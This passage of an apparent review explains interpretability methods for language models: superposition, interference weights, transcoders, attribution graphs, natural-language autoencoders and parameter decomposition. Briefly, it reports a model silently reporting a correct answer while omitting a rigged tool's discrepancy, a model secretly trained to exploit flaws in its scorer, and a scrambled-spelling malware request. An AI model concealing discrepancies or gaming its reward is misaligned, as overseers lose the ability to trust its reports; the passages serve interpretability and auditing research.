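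In the models Pearce and colleagues trained on various tasks, a few eigenvectors often accounted for most of what a layer did. An earlier version of the work, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that the eigenvectors were easier to interpret when training included noise and a penalty on large weights.

Bilinear layers can replace ordinary ones in many settings, according to Pearce and colleagues, but developers have to choose them before training. They also simplify the analysis of only one layer at a time, because the products grow as layers are stacked. The output of one bilinear layer contains products of two inputs, a second layer raises that to four inputs, and 12 layers raise it to as many as 4,096. The softmax in the attention between these layers complicates the calculation further.

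### A whole language model in tables

In 2026, Anthropic researchers expanded a complete one-layer language model, including its MLP layer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes how they avoided the usual obstacles. They trained the model without normalisation, kept the softmax of the attention heads as a separate step, and replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder. A transcoder is a wider substitute trained to imitate the original layer, with units that are rarely active and easier to interpret.

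Six kinds of tables remained, connecting tokens, positions, transcoder units and logits. Together with the softmax and the transcoder, they reproduce the model's predictions, except for the transcoder's errors. The model has a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens and a width of 256, but multiplying out its 2.9 million parameters gave about 331 million virtual weights. Each has a labelled start and end, but some of the largest connect tokens that never follow each other in the training text.

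## Why can a large weight be irrelevant or harmful?

A network usually has to represent many more things than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses to represent them overlap. When we multiply its matrices, these overlaps show up as connections that serve no purpose. This overlap may also explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the text. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked at how Google's Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, they found three active polysemantic neurons but none devoted to red. We can't conclude that the text is about red just because one of these neurons is active.

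Researchers call a property such as "red" or "written in French" a feature, although they have no agreed definition of the term. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) suggests that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper explains polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlaps cause errors, but these are rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, as a reference to Martin Luther King is absent from most tokens.

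### Three features in a plane

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0)  u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −1/2. Suppose the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

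| Features present | Sum of directions | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it disturbs the readings of the other two, but ReLU removes the error. When two are active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this case from one where none are active.

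If each of the three features is independently present on 1% of tokens, two or more occur together on only 0.03% of tokens. The squared error, summed over the three features, then averages about 0.00015 per token. It would average 0.01 if the network left one feature out and gave each of the other two its own dimension. If each feature is present on half of tokens, leaving one out gives the lower error.

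Both entries of the vector in this example are polysemantic, because the first changes with all three features and the second with two.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their toy network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and didn't store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that larger networks also use superposition, but they say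 it's very unclear how far the toy results generalise.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove that a network uses superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. If two features each line up with their own neuron and we rotate both features by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, even though the features are still at right angles to each other. Shi and colleagues describe another cause: random starting values put several features on one neuron even though the network has room for all of them. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model.

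The token vectors themselves, however, must overlap. The one-layer language model that Anthropic expanded into tables has 4,096 tokens and only 256 dimensions. If the token vectors have length 1, a standard bound implies that the dot product between two of them has a typical (root-mean-square) size of at least 0.06. Each overlap is small, but every token overlaps with thousands of others.

### From overlapping features to interference weights

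When features overlap, so do the connections between them. Suppose the network with three features only has to copy each one to its own output. The virtual weights are the dot products of the directions:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The ideal table would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, but no product of matrices that passes through two dimensions can produce it. The six entries of −0.5 are interference weights, which contribute nothing useful and cause errors when features occur together. If we could train the nine entries separately, these six would fall to roughly zero.

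In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two ways to define interference weights in general. One compares each virtual weight with the value it would have if training could set it directly. The other removes the weight and checks whether the loss rises. They prefer the second for most purposes, but both take a lot of computation. Anthropic already works with tens of millions of features, and even ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections.

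Ignoring all small weights fails when useful and interference weights are of similar size, though it would save a lot of work. Olah and colleagues reproduced this problem in a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They had already seen the same pattern in a real one-layer language model, among the connections of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. Comparing training runs can still help distinguish the useful weights. When the team trained two copies of a simpler network from different random starting values, the useful weights were large and positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

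Some interference weights are measurably harmful. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a learned method to rank the virtual weights of such a toy network. Removing the lowest-ranked weights brought the loss below that of the complete network.

Interference weights may also make networks easier to fool. As superposition formed in one of Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. Olah and colleagues nevertheless think, without being fully convinced, that people studying whether a model has the intended goals can probably ignore these weights.

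### How a transcoder works

To look for interference in a real model, researchers need units with clearer meanings than neurons, such as those of a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

This has the same form as an ordinary MLP layer. Researchers call the units features too, and what makes them different from neurons is the training loss:

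‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises differences from the original layer's output, and the second penalises feature activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation.

As with neurons, the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the first feature's output weights and the second feature's input weights. This weight is the same for every text. Multiplying it by the first feature's activation in a particular text gives that feature's direct effect on the second feature's input.

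We can also multiply a feature's input weights by the embedding matrix to see which tokens increase its input most. For one feature in GPT-2 small, these tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features from another model and, for 41 of them, found a clear pattern in the texts that activated the feature.

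### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, applies these ideas to the one-layer model. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code. The model has four attention heads, and the transcoder replaces the MLP layer's 1,024 neurons with 4,096 features.

The model's inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, or 5,120 in all. Its outputs are 4,096 logits. Six families of virtual weights connect them:

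| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Inputs to features, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Inputs to logits, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Inputs to features, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Inputs to inputs, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
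| **Total** | | **331,350,016** |

This is about 115 times the number of parameters in the original model. The expansion gives every pair of units its own entry without adding new abilities. In the original, all these connections share the 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

### Why "IN" favours "utions"

The training data includes paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Turner and colleagues split this prediction into three parts, none of which scores "E" highest. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION", which would make the non-existent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" has the highest combined score because all three parts give it a fairly high score.

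The direct path combines the effects of the token "IN" and its position. The largest direct weight from "IN" alone goes to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction on that data, it makes the prediction worse. If the weight could have been set separately, nothing in the training data would have made it large. But the vectors for "IN" and "utions" share 256 dimensions with the vectors for all the other tokens, so changing this weight would also change many useful ones.

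The weight does little damage, because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions" so far that it remains very improbable.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The size of a virtual weight therefore doesn't show how much it affects the predictions, or whether it improves them. Turner and colleagues measure these separately.

Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight:

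effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[aᵀ F a]  where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p is the next-token distribution, and E is the average over the training text. The matrix F describes how sensitive the softmax is to changes in the logits. If the weight leads directly to a single logit j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the unit the weight comes from. For a weight from a token, s is 1 when that token is the current one and 0 otherwise.

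Suppose a weight adds 1 to a token's logit. If the token has a probability of 0.3, the estimate for that position is ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 nats. If the probability is 0.001, the estimate is 0.0005 nats, about 200 times smaller, although the weight is the same.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is missing. For a weight that leads to logit j, it is

helpfulness(w) = E[ log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w·1(j = t) ]

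where t is the token that actually comes next and 1(j = t) is 1 if j is that token and 0 otherwise. In the example with a probability of 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats if token j comes next and lowers it by 0.21 if it doesn't. So the weight is helpful on average if token j comes next more than 21% of the time in such contexts. If the probability is 0.001 and the token never comes next, the weight is harmful, but removing it only lowers the loss by 0.0006 nats.

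The weight from "IN" to "utions" is also harmful, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Those weights all lead to plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" ranked first and "E" second.

The researchers estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples, because it takes far more computation to measure for weights that don't lead directly to a logit. It also takes a lot of text, since most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

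### When size is a good guide and when it isn't

A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest output weights, which favour the Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters, help. Another responds mainly to the endings of French and other European words, but its largest output weights favour Arabic script and are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list but still leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

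Large weights can also cancel each other. A third feature is active at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Positions also affect the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so these weights are of little use for predicting when it is active. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight. The strong negative weights of other white-space tokens matter more. Attention supplies a signal that the text is code, and the negative weights cancel this signal at those tokens, so the feature is active mainly at line breaks.

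In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the most effective weights were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weights of medium effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones. Training seems to correct harmful weights that have a large effect but leave those that have a small effect.

### How many weights are worth keeping

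Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Removing 70% lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only about 1%, and removing 85% lowers it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But with only 1% of the virtual weights left, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions became much worse even when the researchers kept the most effective ones. (Unlike ordinary pruning, this doesn't correspond to an edit of the model's file, because each stored parameter contributes to many virtual weights.)

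So most virtual weights are dispensable, but tens of millions are not. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. If that holds for the whole model, about 158 million virtual weights help at least slightly. Some of the measured effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but excluding those still leaves tens of percent of the sample.

Most of these weights help very little. From the sample, the researchers estimate that keeping 2.43% of all virtual weights would preserve 90% of the helpful weights' total benefit. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These figures assume that the effects of single weights add up, which they don't when many weights are missing at once. The total effect of the harmful weights in the sample was about a thirteenth of that of the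 helpful ones.

### Would different units help?

Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering out interference won't be enough to make the model readable, and that researchers need a better basis, meaning a better set of units for describing it. For example, suppose any of 100 tokens that end a word can precede any of 100 tokens that begin one. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights. With one unit for "end of a word" and another for "beginning of a word", it takes only 201 weights, with 100 into the first unit, one between the two units and 100 out of the second.

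This is plausible because the 158 million helpful weights all come from about 5 million numbers in the model and the transcoder, so they must contain a lot of repetition. But the team hasn't found such a basis, and the repetition may not follow categories that people would recognise. A compact description can still be unreadable, as the original parameters are.

The transcoder is an obvious part to improve. Turner and colleagues note that several of its features are still polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders trained on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the later layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for around half of all feature activity. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, features without a matching neuron were much less likely to appear in both than features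 with one. Two transcoders for the same layer, with a million features each, had only about 22,000 in common. Virtual weights between features without a matching neuron may therefore depend partly on chance in the transcoder's training.

Neurons may also be better units than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. When they fixed all but about 200 neurons at their average activation, the model still behaved almost normally. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but less so when weakly active. Transcoders did better on specific two-word phrases. In about three quarters of cases, a transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase, while a single neuron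 almost never did.

The "utions" example doesn't depend on any of this, because its weight connects two tokens directly and so can't be the result of a misinterpreted feature. One-layer models are easier to study in this respect because both ends of many connections have a known meaning. In deeper models, most connections run between internal units whose meaning researchers first have to work out.

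The exact percentages are harder to generalise because the model is tiny, has no normalisation, and was still improving when training stopped. Both measures take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model, but there are signs of the same problem in larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that many of the strongest connections between transcoder features are meaningful, but that some tokens with strong connections to a feature fail to activate it. According to Olah and colleagues, Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing*, which follows the computation on one text at a time, mainly to avoid interference weights.

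## Can researchers follow the computation on one text instead?

Researchers can avoid most interference weights by studying one prompt at a time instead of seeking a description that holds for every text. A weight affects a prediction only if the unit it starts from is active. On a text without the token "IN", for example, the large weight from "IN" to "utions" contributes nothing.

Following the computation on one text makes the problem much smaller. In 2025, Anthropic built a substitute with 30 million features for the MLP layers of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those features could form about 450 trillion pairs, but on average only 235 features are active at each token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 2,350 active features, which form fewer than three million pairs.

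As with the matrix products of Elhage and colleagues, holding the prompt's attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed also makes every path outside the MLP layers linear, so we can add up the paths' effects. The MLP layers are still nonlinear, so the method needs a substitute for them.

### Replacing the MLP layers

The substitute in *Circuit Tracing* is a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

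a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the MLP layer's output. The matrices W and D are learned. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to 0 and leaves larger ones unchanged. As with ordinary transcoders, training penalises inaccuracy and feature activity.

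A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter results because its features can write to several layers, and models often amplify the same feature in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The Anthropic team tested this on an 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, the team used only prompts that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The figure is low partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors accumulate.

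A model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular prediction, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation divisors from the original's forward pass, and add an error term to each imitated MLP output so that it equals the real one. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because a worse transcoder would also match, with larger error terms.

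### A graph of one prediction

Researchers then draw an attribution graph, using an extension of a method by Dunefsky and colleagues. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The strength of the connection between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the virtual weight between them, which includes any paths through the fixed attention patterns.

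Suppose a feature for Texas receives input from three nodes. A Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. The token "state" contributes 0.5, and an error term contributes −1. The Texas feature's total input is 2.5, and the graph accounts for all of it. But the error term has no incoming connections, so anyone tracing the computation backwards has to stop there.

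Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then read texts that activate the remaining features, label the features and group similar ones.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test whether the original works the same way. They change the activations of a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

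### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate how the model produces this answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

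In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it raises the logits of capital cities. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

The team then intervened in the original model:

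| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" weakens and the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

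The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The last result is the most convincing, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. Effects on other features are weaker evidence because the technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph.

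### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Other groups have reproduced many of the findings on smaller models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced free software for open-weight models, and a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath with researchers from five organisations counts over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. Training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the Llama model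 took 17 hours on eight graphics processors. The basic replacement model remains much less reliable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still puts its agreement with the original model at about 50%.

Some failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Presumably an induction head found the token that followed the previous "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could explain this step from the weights of their small models. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph also doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Researchers have since proposed an extension that covers attention.

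Error terms can also hide the important part of a computation. When the Anthropic team gave Claude a malware request in scrambled spelling, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

Leaving out inactive features makes the method feasible, but it can also remove part of the explanation for an answer. For example, Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. If Claude answers because those features were suppressed, the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this kind of comparison requires them to guess what to look for.

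### From one prompt to others

The joint review calls attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 or how it gets from Dallas to Austin, but not how it adds numbers or stores facts in general.

Labels that fit one prompt may not fit another. The Anthropic team collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that seemed to mean "say 'during'" was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger transcoders tended to be even more specific.

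Addition of small numbers is an exception, because researchers can test every case. On 36 + 59, one group of Claude's features computes the last digit of the sum, 5, while others estimate its size. Together they give 95. The researchers then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the virtual weights between features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of these connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. So graphs can lead researchers to general rules, but this required a small, complete set of prompts, and no such set exists for most of what a language model does.

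Even here, the graphs missed geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, somewhat like the small networks that add on a circle. The transcoder instead gives separate features for combinations of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. According to the joint review, transcoders can "shatter" structures like the helix into many pieces.

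### The same answer by a different method

A transcoder can also be accurate and still be wrong about how the model works. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of every entry in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these ReLU units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 in the rest. The original network uses three active units for this input. The transcoder instead learned a single feature that detected the whole input and reproduced it, because training penalises one active feature less than three. Its output was correct, but it had memorised the input, which the original network had not. Olah largely fixed the problem in this example by also training the transcoder to match how the network's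 output responds to small changes in the input.

Cross-layer transcoders can also give the right outputs while misrepresenting the steps that produced them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests one on a small logical network whose steps are known. The network first checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then checks whether both are true. The transcoder gave the right answers but went from the inputs to the final result in one step. Its training penalty encourages this because the penalty rises only a little when an already active early feature writes to later layers, but rises more when another feature activates later.

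This bias hides intermediate steps, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas step in the Dallas example. But the model may have intermediate steps that a graph doesn't show. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

The Anthropic team's own measurements suggest a similar limit. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the team made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly diverged after that. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) adds that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network,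 so its features are hard to relate to the network's parameters.

### Turning activations into sentences

Attribution graphs also take a lot of time to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves". In newer methods, researchers train a language model to describe activations in words.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into the prompt of a second model, the oracle, along with a question about them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers can train the oracle only on questions with known answers, such as questions about a system prompt that it can't see.

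Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by training two models together, both of which start as copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single residual-stream vector h and generates a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction ĥ, which the researchers measure as

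1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Early versions sometimes drifted into garbled text that still reconstructed well, so the team now first trains both models on ordinary text summaries.

Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line. The verbaliser for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also mentioned a rabbit at that point. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the verbaliser's description. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse"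 and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

Researchers can also use each approach to check the other. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this: features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92".

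But the descriptions often contain false details, and this didn't improve with training. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about what the model was computing.

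Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. AI agents using the verbaliser could identify this hidden aim without seeing the training data. The result depended on the layer, and descriptions from a verbaliser for a later layer didn't mention the aim. A correct description also reveals only something about what an activation represents, not which weights produced the activation.

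## Can a trained network's weights be split into understandable parts?

Parameter decomposition works on a model's weights, whereas transcoders and verbalisers describe its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one text. The interpretability company Goodfire has published the most advanced version so far. Its *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. On a text where the model needs neither fact, removing both from the weights should not change the model's output.

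### Splitting a small matrix

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two matrices, one with every entry equal to 2 and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum piece | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Difference piece | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
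| Whole matrix | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | (3, 1) |

Each piece is a column of numbers times a row, like ROME's edits. The row determines what the piece reads from the input, and the column determines where it writes the result. The sum piece reads the total of the two inputs, and the difference piece reads the first minus the second. The input (1, 1) uses only the sum piece because its difference is zero, while (1, 0) uses both. The stored number 3 is 2 from one piece plus 1 from the other, so looking at the four entries separately would reveal neither piece.

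There are infinitely many other ways to split the same matrix. For example, we could split it by columns, into a piece with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). The input (1, 0) then needs only one piece, but (1, 1) needs both. Which split needs fewer pieces depends on the inputs that occur, so researchers can't choose a split from the weights alone.

### Four requirements

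In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues set out four requirements for a good decomposition:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few pieces as possible for any one text.
3. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the third requirement, we could split the matrix into a lookup table with one entry per input. Suppose the small matrix only ever receives the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). We could use the sum piece, the difference piece and both column pieces, so that each input needs just one. Together these add up to twice the original matrix, but we could add more pieces to cancel the surplus and treat them as unneeded for every input. Every output would be correct as long as we removed all the unneeded pieces. The third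 requirement rules this out because keeping some of the unneeded pieces can change the output. For the input (1, 0), keeping the sum piece as well as the column piece gives (5, 3) instead of (3, 1).

The third requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should be enough for both. Explanations of single predictions could then add up to an explanation of the whole model, which attribution graphs don't provide.

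### How training enforces them

The pieces start out random, and training adjusts them while the original model stays fixed. Each matrix is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each u is a column and each vᵀ a row. The term Δ is whatever the pieces leave over, so the first requirement always holds, and a penalty keeps Δ small.

A second network uses the model's activations to predict a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every piece at every token. The training program then multiplies each piece by a factor m between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can get any factor from 0 to 1. The program runs the model with these altered matrices. The loss increases with the importances and with the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions.

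These two terms conflict. On the input (1, 0), giving the second network's difference piece an importance of 0 would reduce the penalty. But the output would then be (2 + m, 2 − m), which is correct only when m happens to be 1, so the divergence would push the importance back up.

Each piece is a column times a row, which is already simple, but two unrelated pieces that write to the same place can merge into one. A further penalty therefore favors pieces that matter on fewer texts.

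### From APD to VPD

The method was not applied to a language model until its third version. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each piece was a full set of weights for the network, so a hundred pieces took a hundred times the memory. APD used gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to an output, kept the k highest-scoring pieces and removed the rest. The researchers had to choose k in advance, and APD worked only for a narrow range of settings.

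In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made each piece a column times a row instead of a complete set of weights, and replaced the gradient scores with learned importances. Their method, SPD, also removes unneeded pieces by random amounts during training. On a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD started with 20 pieces. It used five, one for each feature, and shrank the others almost to nothing.

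Another toy network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD split its output matrix into 100 pieces, roughly one per function. With SPD, the researchers instead found 50 pieces that all work together as a single mechanism. They no longer believe the decomposition they first published, and they blame it on a bad choice of k.

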